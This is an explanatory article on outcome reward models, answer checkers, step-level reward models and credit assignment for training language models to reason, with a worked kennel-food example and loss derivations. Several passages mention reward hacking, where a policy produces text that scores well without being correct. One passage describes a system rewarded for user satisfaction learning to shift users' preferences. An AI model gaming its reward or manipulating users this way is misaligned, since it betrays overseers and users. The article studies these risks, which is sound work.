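# Outcome reward models and final-answer rewards in training language models to reason

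## Basic concepts: reasoning traces, final answers and rewards

A language model can learn to solve multi-step problems from feedback only on whether the final result of each attempt was correct. Researchers call this outcome supervision, in contrast to process supervision, in which a person or a program judges every intermediate step. In an early example, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used final answers to train a model that graded solutions to school arithmetic problems. By 2025, developers were using final answers directly as the reward in large training runs for "reasoning models". Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for language models as increasingly dependent on such rewards. It collects 69 papers, all published since January 2024, on the main difficulty with these rewards, which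 is working out what part of a long attempt earned the result.

### How a language model writes a solution

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because picking tokens involves chance, a model given the same problem twice usually produces two different solutions.

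In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation is a policy, and a language model fits that description. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, set out the correspondence: the situation is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Nothing unexpected happens between one action and the next, since the only effect of choosing a token is that the text grows by that token. (A model that browses the web or runs code is in a different position, because the web page or the computer also responds.)

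A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, usually in steps of a line or a sentence each. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the problem to the final answer. Writing out the reasoning can improve accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give the answer without any steps, the share of test problems it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

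Rollouts vary widely in length. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem and an average of about 23,000 for the model DeepSeek-R1 on a hard mathematics competition. In one set-up where models repaired software, a rollout took about 64 rounds of action and response and 131,000 tokens. The "final answer" in that set-up is the resulting state, such as a program that now passes its tests.

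### One problem, two rollouts

GSM8K, the dataset of Cobbe and colleagues, contains 8,500 arithmetic problems that people wrote for it, each taking two to eight steps to solve. One problem is to find how much food a kennel needs for a week if it keeps three German Shepherds, which eat 5 kg each a day, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kg each a day. The correct answer is 147 kg. The two solutions below are condensed from the output of six-billion-parameter models, and this example treats them as two rollouts of one policy.

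| | Rollout ending in 147 | Rollout ending in 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | German Shepherds: 5 × 3 = 15 kg a day | German Shepherd: 5 × 7 = 35 kg a week |
| Step 2 | Bulldogs: 3 × 2 = 6 kg a day | Bulldogs: 2 × 7 = 14 kg a week |
| Step 3 | Together: 15 + 6 = 21 kg a day | Together: 35 + 14 = 49 kg a week |
| Step 4 | For a week: 21 × 7 = 147 kg | |
| Outcome label | correct | incorrect |

An outcome label applies to the whole rollout, and all the information it carries is in the bottom row. A step label applies to a single step, and annotators need a rule for assigning it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something false or that must be undone to reach a correct solution. They counted every step before the mistake as correct, and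 the mistake and every step after it as incorrect.

Under that rule, the first line of the 49 kg rollout probably counts as correct, since one German Shepherd does eat 35 kg a week and a later line could still multiply by three. An annotator who took the line to cover all three dogs would disagree. For ambiguous steps, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave their annotators a third label, "neutral". The first mistake is in the second line, which multiplies the number of bulldogs by the number of days and leaves out how much a bulldog eats. The third line adds 35 and 14 correctly but still counts as incorrect, because the label covers the solution up to that point. The step labels therefore add the location of the error.

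They add nothing for the 147 kg rollout, since all four steps are sound. But a correct answer does not guarantee sound steps. Uesato and colleagues give a solution to a problem about a classroom with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children. The model wrote that there were 3 boys, repeated this line after line, and then added 90 girls, 30 boys and 3 nongendered children to get the correct total of 123. A solution has a trace error when its final answer is correct but at least one step is wrong. This solution gets the same outcome label as a flawless one.

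### Labels, learned scorers and checkers

Writers on the subject often use "outcome reward" for several different things, so it helps to keep them apart.

Outcome supervision determines what a label describes but does not specify where the label comes from. Lightman and colleagues usually obtained outcome labels by checking the final answer automatically, but they note that people could also provide them. In one experiment, the labels came from a large model that judged solutions step by step.

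An answer checker is a fixed program that produces outcome labels. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so the checker only has to compare two strings of digits. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a simple rule could find it, and ran the model's programs against prepared test cases. A checker needs no training, but somebody has to supply the reference answer or the tests. For the second kennel rollout, the checker compares the final answer, 49, with the reference answer, 147, and returns "incorrect" without using the lines above the answer.

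An outcome reward model, or ORM, is a language model trained on many rollouts with outcome labels to estimate the probability that a given solution is correct. For the two kennel rollouts, a good ORM might return 0.93 and 0.08 (invented figures). Once trained, it needs no reference answer, so it can score solutions to problems that nobody has solved yet, but its scores can be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues show one of their largest scorers giving a low score to a correct solution, possibly because the problem used the number 4 in two ways. A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step instead.

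Outcome supervision does not require an outcome reward model (ORM). DeepSeek-AI used checkers for mathematics, code and logic, and did not use learned reward models for any reasoning tasks. It avoided them because retraining them takes extra resources and because they are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy finds text that scores well without being good.

Outcome reward models (ORMs) differ from the reward models behind ordinary chat assistants, which learn from human preferences. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that a preference model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response the judge preferred. The model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 2.1 for a kennel solution means little by itself, whereas an ORM's score of 0.93 estimates the probability that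 the solution's final answer is correct.

Preference labels also differ from outcome labels, which mark each solution separately. A larger model in the same paper by Cobbe and colleagues answered the kennel problem with 56 kg. A judge comparing 49 with 56 would normally have to pick one, perhaps the better written, but outcome labels would mark both incorrect. A checker, unlike a preference model, is not trained on anyone's judgements. One training run can include both a checker and a preference model. DeepSeek-AI added a preference model for helpfulness, based on 66,000 pairs, although the preferences came from another language model rather than from people.

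Researchers use these terms differently. Lambert notes that some trained a preference-style model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution and called it an ORM. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, apply the name to models that score a whole response, including those that learn from preferences. The safest way to tell what kind of model is meant is to check which labels it was trained on.

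### Two uses of a score

One use of a score is to choose among finished solutions. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each test problem, scored them all, and returned the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N, with N equal to 100 here. It does not change the policy, and it can succeed only if at least one sample is correct, so it would fail if the policy wrote 49 or 56 every time. The probability that at least one of k samples is correct is called pass@k. A checker is little help in choosing because it needs the reference answer, and anyone who already has that for a new question has no need to choose.

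The scorer's other use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The policy writes rollouts, each rollout receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that rollouts like the well-rewarded ones become more probable. Because the policy itself changes, developers don't need the scorer once training ends. Checkers work well here because training problems can come with their answers.

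Uesato and colleagues used a simple version. Their model generated 96 solutions to each problem. They kept the solutions that reached the correct final answer, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process. Liu and colleagues treat filtering training data as a separate use of reward models, but in this loop the filter acts as a reward of one or zero. The 147 kg rollout and the classroom solution with its 3 boys would be eligible for imitation, while the 49 kg rollout would not.

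### A reward at the end and credit along the way

When the outcome label is the reward, the last token of the 147 kg rollout gets a reward of one and every other token gets zero. In the 49 kg rollout, every token gets zero. A reward that is zero everywhere except at the end of a rollout is called sparse.

Credit assignment is the task of working out which tokens, steps or turns caused a rollout to succeed or fail. A person can see that the 49 kg rollout failed because it never multiplies by three German Shepherds and never uses the bulldogs' 3 kg, and that the word "therefore" before the total did no harm. But every part of the rollout receives the same reward of zero. The problem is much older than language models and already affected programs that learned board games from wins and losses around 1960.

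Two more concepts make credit precise. The value of a point in a rollout is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of getting the answer right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy solves the kennel problem in 40 of 100 attempts, so the value at the start is 0.40. If it succeeds 70 times in 100 after the line "5 × 3 = 15 kg a day", the value there is 0.70. If it succeeds only 15 times in 100 after "5 × 7 = 35 kg a week", because it often fails to account for all three dogs, the value there is 0.15.

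Value is always defined for a particular policy. Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2021 that solutions that went off course soon became unrecoverable, so for their models the value after a mistake was close to zero. The reasoning models of 2025 often go back and check earlier lines, so the same mistake may lower the value much less.

Advantage is how much better an action turned out, or is expected to turn out, than the policy's average at that point. In the kennel example, it is the chance of success after a step minus the chance before it. The first line of the good rollout has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and the first line of the bad one has an advantage of 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated these differences on competition mathematics problems and found that most steps had an advantage at or near zero. In their example solution, a single step was decisive, and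 the model always reached the correct answer after it.

Advantage measures how a step changes this policy's chance of reaching a correct final answer, so it can disagree with a step label, which is a judgement of the step itself. The line about 35 kg is true of one German Shepherd and would probably count as correct under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, yet its advantage here is negative. Liu and colleagues note more generally that a logically correct step need not raise the probability of a correct final answer.

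An ORM that outputs a probability after every token can look just like a value function. Lambert distinguishes the two by how they are trained. An ORM learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions, while a value function learns during reinforcement learning from the changing policy's rollouts and is used to compute advantages.

For the kennel problem, outcome supervision reduces all of this to a one and a zero, neither of which contains any information about counting the dogs. Over many thousands of rollouts, though, solutions that count the dogs should reach the right answer more often than solutions that do not, so repeated training may provide some of the information that a single label lacks. It could equally strengthen habits like those in the classroom solution, which earns the same reward as sound work. What a model can learn about reasoning from a signal that records only whether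 the result was right is therefore an empirical question.

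## Why final answers are used when labels for each step are scarce

An outcome label omits much of the information in a solution, but it takes almost no work to produce. Once a problem has a reference answer, a program can grade any number of attempts by comparing each final answer with it. No such program exists for the steps of a written solution, so the first large collections of step labels came from people who read solutions line by line.

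### The supply of labels

Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 GSM8K training problems, then labelled all 750,000 automatically by checking each final answer against the reference answer. People had to write the problems and reference answers beforehand, but labelling the solutions took no human time. The researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contained serious errors.

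| Dataset | Labeller | Problems | Solutions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, 2021 | Answer checker | 7,500 | 750,000 | 750,000 outcome labels |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | People | 530 | 1,560 | 9,856 step labels |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | People | 12,000 | 75,000 | 800,000 step labels |

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had annotators label solutions to school arithmetic problems, with a reference solution in front of them. They tested 91 candidates on four solutions each and accepted 21. They later discarded all the training labels from four of the 21, who disagreed too often with other annotators on solutions that two people had labelled. Discarding those labels and dropping ambiguous problems removed about a fifth of the data.

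PRM800K, the OpenAI dataset from Lightman and colleagues, is far bigger. To qualify, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the researchers mixed further test questions into their work unannounced. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after the researchers removed quality-control items and unfinished work. To get more from each hour of labelling, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current step-level model rated highly. In a smaller simulation, with a large model replacing the labellers, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

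PRM800K has about as many labels as the 2021 outcome dataset but covers a tenth as many solutions. Doubling PRM800K would take another large round of human work, while running the model again would double the outcome dataset. The PRM800K team also could not afford to repeat the collection to test its own design choices.

### Difficulties besides cost

Labelling each step requires first dividing the reasoning into steps, and the division determines what each label refers to. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, which works for short algebra but less well for a reasoning model that tries an approach, drops it and starts again. Liu and colleagues describe systems that merge neighbouring steps or split the text according to the model's confidence. *StepWiser* (2025) divides the reasoning into coherent chunks.

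A step can also be correct without being useful. The PRM800K instructions reserved "positive" for steps that made progress and "neutral" for correct steps that did not. In the first phase of collection, labellers sometimes followed a solution through a long series of neutral steps. The researchers then had to choose whether a neutral step should count for or against a solution, and counting it in favour worked better.

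Expertise is scarce too, and people disagree most about solutions with correct final answers, where step labels would add most because an answer checker misses the mistakes. When Uesato and colleagues asked two people to find the first mistake in a training solution, they agreed 92% of the time. When asked whether all the steps were sound in a solution with a correct final answer, they agreed 87% of the time. Corrected for chance, on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement fell much more steeply, from 0.915 to 0.34. Some of that fall is probably an artefact, because few solutions in the second set were flawed, which lowers this measure. But the researchers also found that mistakes were subtler when the final answer was right.

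The last difficulty appears only in training. Suppose a learned step judge wrongly approves one bad solution in fifty. That does little harm when the judge ranks a fixed batch of solutions. But reinforcement learning rewards the policy for the bad solutions the judge approves, so the policy produces more of them, and they can become a large share of its output.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers tried a step-level reward model and abandoned it for similar reasons. According to the paper, a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether a step is correct because automatic annotation may be poor and manual annotation does not scale. A learned step-level reward model also leads to reward hacking and resource-intensive retraining, and the paper gives the same two reasons for not using outcome reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that step-level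 models are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but reports that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the overhead.

This account comes from one project and includes no published measurements, and the developers caution that their failure does not show the approach cannot work. The objection about reward hacking is a stronger argument for using answer checkers instead of learned judges than for rewarding outcomes instead of steps. Liu and colleagues suspect that step-level models do poorly in reinforcement learning because their training sets are small, so the shortage of labels may be the cause here too.

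### Making step labels from final answers

One response is to turn easily obtained outcome labels into step labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, had a second model, the "completer", finish the problem eight times, and checked the eight answers against the reference. For training, they counted a step as good if at least one continuation succeeded. The alternative is to record the fraction that succeed, which estimates the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that point. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder competition dataset.

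Labeling steps by sampling continuations requires no human annotators, but it takes a lot of computation. A solution with ten steps and eight continuations per step needs 80 extra generations, while an outcome label needs none. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so if all steps are equally long, the extra text is about as long as 36 full solutions. At an assumed average of five steps, the 440,000 solutions would have needed 17.6 million continuations. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the expense but judged it well below that of human annotation.

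Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, use a binary search to reduce the number of continuations needed. Training a step-level model requires only the location of the first mistake, so the search starts in the middle of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the mistake must come later; if none does, it probably came earlier. Each test halves the number of steps left to search. For *M* steps and *k* continuations per test, the number of continuations grows with *k* log *M* instead of *kM*, so the ten-step solution needs about four tests and 32 continuations. The method produced more than 1.5 million step labels.

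The search is based on the assumption that a continuation never reaches the right answer from a wrong step, but some do. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake 5% of the time, the mistake will be labeled "good" in 19% of cases with four continuations and 34% with eight, because one success is enough. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared automatic labels with their own for 160 GSM8K steps. Agreement reached 86% with four continuations, then declined as they added more. The 86% figure somewhat overstates the dataset's accuracy, because it came from a 70-billion-parameter completer, while the training labels came from a 7-billion-parameter model with eight continuations.

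The problem may get worse as models improve. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a completer that reflects on its work corrects an earlier error, which gives the wrong step too high a score. In the kennel problem, a good completer could notice that "2 × 7 = 14 kg" ignores how much a bulldog eats, correct the step and reach 147.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained step-level models on labels from different sources. They tested whether each model could find the first wrong step in a solution, or confirm that there was none, and scored it by F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions and has a maximum of 100. The model trained on human labels from PRM800K scored 56.5, compared with 46.5 for labels from an AI judge and 40.1 for labels from continuations,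 although the human set was the smallest. Continuation labels gave the best results on GSM8K, but on olympiad-level problems they scored only 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels.

Their explanation is that continuations measure the chance of future success, while the test requires judging whether a step is correct. When they kept only the solutions where the AI judge and the continuations placed the error at the same step, about 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it did about as well as one trained on the judge's full set. So the continuation method saves human labour, but its output is closer to a value estimate than to a step label. It also needs a reference answer, so it can't be used for tasks without one.

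### When outcome labels suit a task

Outcome labels are a good choice when the task has a checkable result, the checker is reliable, and the model sometimes succeeds. If every attempt at a problem fails, the labels are all zero and give no reason to prefer one attempt to another. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs, the policy generated 16 attempts at each problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of the 16 succeeds about 15% of the time; with a 0.1% chance, less than 2% of the time.

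Mathematics problems with a short answer meet the conditions well, provided they are neither impossible nor trivial for the model. Proof problems have no short answer to match. Even when there is one, matching can fail if a correct answer comes in an unexpected form, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that using a language model to compare a short answer with the reference is fairly robust.

*Programming* has unit tests, which run the code on prepared inputs. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

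*Formal proofs* have the strongest checkers. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every inference is valid, so a correct outcome guarantees correct steps, whereas a correct boxed answer can follow from faulty ones. The formal statement may still fail to capture the intended theorem. The harder condition to meet is success, because a policy may attempt a difficult theorem thousands of times without completing a proof.

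For some agent tasks, a program can easily check the outcome, such as whether a simulated household robot put the right object in the right place or whether repaired software passes its tests. But rollouts are long and slow, and most may fail early in training. Continuations also take a lot of computing resources, because each one needs a copy of the environment in the state it had reached, and no such copy exists for a conversation with a real user.

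Essays don't meet the first condition because they have no reference answer and competent readers disagree about them. *DeepSeek-R1* says that comparing responses with a reference generalises poorly to long-form writing, and its developers relied on training the model to imitate examples for creative writing. They used their preference model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

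*Open research questions* vary in whether their answers can be checked. A result on an unsolved conjecture may be checkable if somebody has stated the conjecture formally. But a question such as why a treatment works in some patients and not others has no checker, and the evidence that settles it may take years to arrive.

### The case for step labels

Outcome labels are cheaper than step labels only when the final answer is easy to check. Lightman and colleagues point out that otherwise, a person can decide whether a solution is correct only by looking for its first mistake. Someone who finds that mistake has already done the work of step labelling, and recording only "incorrect" discards its location. Cost is therefore not a reason to prefer outcome labels for essays and open questions.

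Knowing where an error occurs matters most on hard problems. Most attempts at them contain an error somewhere, so learning only that another attempt failed provides little information. In OpenAI's comparison, the model trained on step labels was better at choosing among solutions than the model trained on final answers.

Step labels also favour reasoning that people can follow, because a person has to understand a step to approve it. Uesato and colleagues point out that a correct answer is not enough for a student, who needs the explanation, or for a reader of a factual answer, who needs the sources to rely on it. They also raise the safety concern that a system rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to push users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its own merits, an action would get no extra reward for changing their preferences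 later. This argument is theoretical, and school arithmetic could not test it. Step-by-step feedback also requires people who understand the task well enough to judge the steps. In chip design, a program can measure power consumption and area, but judging each step would take an expert.

### How far AI judges have lowered the price

Since 2025 many developers have used a language model to label the steps. This judge usually works from a rubric, a written set of grading criteria. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), GPT-4o graded each step "good", "neutral" or "bad", which produced 100,000 annotated examples, and the researchers obtained another 100,000 from continuations. Liu and colleagues describe judges that write their own rubric before scoring. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step-level model directly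 on a judge's probabilities, whereas earlier automatic methods depended on known final answers.

In at least one setting, labelling takes up only a minor share of training time. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives timings for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy learning simulated household tasks while an AI annotator marks its failed attempts. A training step took roughly 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 for another method. The policy spent about three quarters of the time generating text. As it improved, annotation calls fell from about 116 per training step to 14. The timings come from shared machines and are rough, but they do not suggest that labelling was the bottleneck.

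Judging open-ended text can still be expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates what it would cost to have Gemini 2.5 Pro check a model's factual claims by web search during training. With 32,768 samples per training step, 300 steps and $35 per thousand searches, the search fees alone come to $344,064. The paper's own reward pipeline, which uses the model's internal representations, cost about $3,800 for the same 300 steps.

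Step labels have become cheaper, but their reliability has improved less clearly. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list known biases of AI judges, including a preference for their own output and for answers in a certain position. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends direct judging where generating continuations takes too much computation, as in dialogue, but predicts noisier labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) still described getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for step-level models. Step labels are less scarce than they were in 2022, but labels accurate enough to stay reliable when a policy is trained against them are still scarce. For tasks with a good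 checker, the final answer remains the cheaper and safer signal.

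## How an outcome reward model is trained and how it scores a full solution

An ORM can rank attempts at a new problem that has no reference answer, which a checker would need. Cobbe and colleagues published the basic method in 2021. They called the model that writes the solutions the generator and the model that scores them the verifier. Uesato and colleagues introduced the name "outcome-supervised reward model" in 2022.

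### The 2021 recipe

The researchers took a pretrained model from the GPT-3 family, called the generator, and trained it for two epochs (passes) on the GSM8K training problems and their human-written solutions. They stopped early because a verifier needs varied solutions, both to learn from and to choose among. With more epochs, the generator's single best guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right peaked within the first few epochs. It then fell because the generator grew overconfident and its solutions became too alike.

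Next, the generator wrote the 100 solutions per training problem that served, with their outcome labels, as the verifier's training data.

The researchers then trained the verifier for one epoch on the labelled solutions. It started as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. They computed its score by taking the network's raw output for one special token reserved in the vocabulary, then shifting and scaling that output with two learned parameters. The outputs for the other tokens could still be used for next-token prediction, and the researchers kept training the verifier on that task too, using the human-written solutions. Each problem had one human solution and 100 sampled ones, so they repeated each human solution 100 times to balance the two kinds of data.

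Let *s*ᵢ be a sampled solution to problem *q*ᵢ, with *T*ᵢ tokens and an outcome label *y*ᵢ of 1 or 0. Let *f* be the verifier's score after the first *t* tokens, and let *h*ⱼ be a human-written solution to problem *q*ⱼ. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, the loss that training tries to make small is

$$L=\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\bigl(f(q_i,s_{i,1:t})-y_i\bigr)^2\;-\;\sum_j\sum_t\log p(h_{j,t}\mid q_j,h_{j,1:t-1})$$

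The squared term measures how far each score is from the outcome label. The logarithmic term is the language-modelling loss, which shrinks as the verifier gives the human text a higher probability. The researchers added the two without weights. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, −*y* log *f* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*), made almost no difference, but leaving out the language-modelling term made the verifier worse. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Lightman and colleagues dropped the language-modelling term and trained with cross-entropy on every token, and that later work did not return to the term as the default.

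### One score at the end or one after every token

The formula assigns a solution's single label to every token, so even the tokens in the first line of the 49 kg kennel rollout have a target of 0. An alternative is to train the model to output only one score, after the last token.

Cobbe and colleagues trained both token-level and solution-level verifiers. Scoring unfinished solutions is harder and noisier, and the token-level verifier improved more slowly at first. But it ended up better than the solution-level verifier and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level one had already begun to overfit. They hypothesised that scoring every token pushes the verifier to evaluate the reasoning throughout, whereas a verifier that scores only complete solutions can memorise the final answers. The verifier is trained on 100 solutions to the kennel problem, and associating "147"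 with "correct" lowers the loss on all of them without helping on any new problem. Memorising the answer doesn't help the verifier score the middle of a solution, before an answer has appeared.

When the researchers trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to discourage memorising, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level one. Token-level training therefore seems to have helped in these experiments mostly by reducing overfitting.

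### Why the copied label produces a value

When a solution's final answer is wrong, even its harmless lines are labeled 0. Those 0s are errors in a single solution, but over many solutions the labels average out to an estimate of how often a solution that reaches a similar point ends in a correct answer.

Suppose that a certain opening, or prefix, appears in *n* of the sampled solutions and that *c* of those solutions end correctly. If the verifier's score at the end of the prefix is *v*, these solutions contribute

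$$c(1-v)^2+(n-c)v^2$$

to the loss. The derivative with respect to *v* is 2(*nv* − *c*), which is zero when *v* = *c*/*n*. The best score is thus the fraction of solutions with this opening that turned out correct. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point. As the number of samples grows, *c*/*n* approaches the probability that the generator reaches the right answer from this prefix, which is the definition of a value. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, give the proof. In the kennel example, if 70 of 100 solutions that open with "5 × 3 = 15 kg a day" succeed, the score after that line should be 0.70, although no training label was ever 0.70.

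The argument depends on having enough samples of each prefix, but most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, where *c*/*n* can only be 0 or 1. In practice, the estimate therefore relies on the network giving similar scores to similar text. The value is also specific to the generator that wrote the samples. When the solution is complete, no text remains to be sampled, so the same output estimates whether the answer is correct.

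Lambert distinguishes ORMs from value functions by what they predict: an ORM predicts whether each token is correct, and a value function predicts the sum of future rewards. But a copied outcome label does not show whether any particular token is correct, so the derivation by Yu and colleagues better describes what this training aims at. The two interpretations can be hard to tell apart in practice because, if a generator rarely recovers from a mistake, the value drops as soon as it makes one. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's scores resembled step labels.

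Cobbe and colleagues show how the score changes over the course of a few handpicked solutions. In a correct one, the score starts out uncertain and then rises. In an incorrect one, it falls gradually, then drops sharply when the solution gives the total spent as $64, omitting two purchases that bring the correct total to $88.

### From scores to one answer

Choosing among finished solutions requires a single score for each. With an ORM, this is usually the score after the last token, because only that score depends on the whole solution. Lambert also describes a variant that averages the raw outputs over all tokens and converts the average into a single probability.

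A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, so scoring a full solution requires combining the step scores. One way is to multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are independent probabilities. Another is to take the lowest score. With step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the product is 0.62 and the minimum is 0.8. The product falls as a solution gets longer, even if every step is correct. For ten steps scored 0.95 each, the product is 0.60, while the minimum is still 0.95.

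Now suppose that a policy writes five solutions to a problem, two ending in 18 and three ending in 20, and that an ORM gives them these scores:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.9, 0.7 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Majority voting ignores the scores and returns 20. Best-of-N returns 18, the answer of the highest-scoring solution. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and also returns 18, which totals 1.6 against 1.2 for 20. Best-of-N and weighted voting would differ if the three solutions ending in 20 had scored 0.6 each. Their total would be 1.8, so weighted voting would return 20, while best-of-N would still return 18. A single inflated score can make best-of-N return a wrong answer, but in weighted voting the combined scores of other solutions can outweigh it. *MedPRMBench* (2026),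 a benchmark for medical reasoning, compares the same three rules.

Cobbe and colleagues combined scoring with majority voting by taking the vote among only the highest-scoring solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

Measuring how well best-of-N works takes some care, because each new set of samples can have a different winner. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, draw *N* solutions once and calculate the average result over every possible subset of size *k*. They rank the solutions by score, best first. With *z*ⱼ = 1 if the solution in place *j* is correct and 0 if it is not, the average is

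$$\sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} z_j\,\frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The upper binomial coefficient counts the subsets in which solution *j* has the highest score, and the lower one counts all subsets. If 18 is the right answer in the example, the two highest-scoring of the five solutions are correct, and best-of-2 accuracy is (4 + 3)/10 = 70%. Picking a single solution at random would succeed 40% of the time.

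### What the 2021 verifiers achieved

Trained on the full GSM8K training set, a six-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that generated one solution per problem. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as roughly equal to making the model 30 times larger. To get this gain, the smaller system had to generate and score 100 solutions for each test problem.

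With few training problems, the verifiers gave no benefit, which the researchers again attributed to memorised answers. Larger verifiers needed fewer problems before they began to help. But the generator's size mattered more than the verifier's, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suspected that the verifiers often relied on coarse cues to tell a particular generator's good solutions from its bad ones, without checking the reasoning thoroughly.

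For the six-billion-parameter models, accuracy also stopped improving at about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then declined, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is such a solution. A set of 100 samples contains at least one about 10% of the time, and a set of 3,200 about 96% of the time. Accuracy can then fall even though the larger set is also more likely to contain a correct solution.

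The same decline has since appeared with far fewer attempts per problem. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers for software repair on different amounts of data and used them to rank up to 32 attempts per problem. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes got worse as they ranked more attempts, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving. The limit of 400 was therefore specific to the 2021 verifiers, and better training can move it.

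### Scoring unfinished solutions

If an ORM's score at a prefix is a value, the ORM can guide the generator while it is still writing a solution. Yu and colleagues built their outcome-supervised value model (OVM) on this idea. The OVM is an ordinary ORM trained with squared error, but they use it to score partial solutions during a search. At each step the generator proposes *K* partial solutions, the search keeps the *b* with the highest values, and the generator writes *K*/*b* continuations of each.

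They argue that outcome labels suit this purpose better than step labels, because a partial solution can be free of errors and still not lead to the correct answer. Their clearest result is on the Game of 24, in which the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. A seven-billion-parameter model succeeded 78.7% of the time when the search considered 20 candidates per step, compared with 11% when it always took the most likely continuation and 11.7% with a majority vote over 100 complete solutions. A first move in this game is rarely wrong in itself, so it makes sense to estimate the chance of still reaching 24. The advantage may be smaller in problems where early mistakes are easy to recognise.

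Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, train a token-supervised value model (TVM) that labels each token with the fraction *c*/*n*, counted from the sampled solutions, instead of copying the outcome to every token. In their illustration, three solutions share an opening and only one is correct, so each token of the opening is labeled 1/3. One of the wrong solutions then branches off, and its remaining tokens are labeled 0. The other two share further tokens, labeled 1/2, until they separate. After that, the correct solution's tokens are labeled 1 and the wrong solution's are labeled 0. These labels need no additional samples, unlike those in *Math-Shepherd*, which generates continuations after each step.

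Lee and colleagues compared the value estimates of both kinds of model with the success rates in 256 sampled solutions per test problem. The typical error fell from 0.281 with an ORM to 0.258 with a TVM for one generator, and from 0.247 to 0.241 for another. The mathematics would suggest a small gain. Summed over solutions that share a prefix, the squared losses of the two methods differ only by a constant, so the same score minimizes both. The TVM removes the noise that arises because a single training batch usually contains only a few of those solutions.

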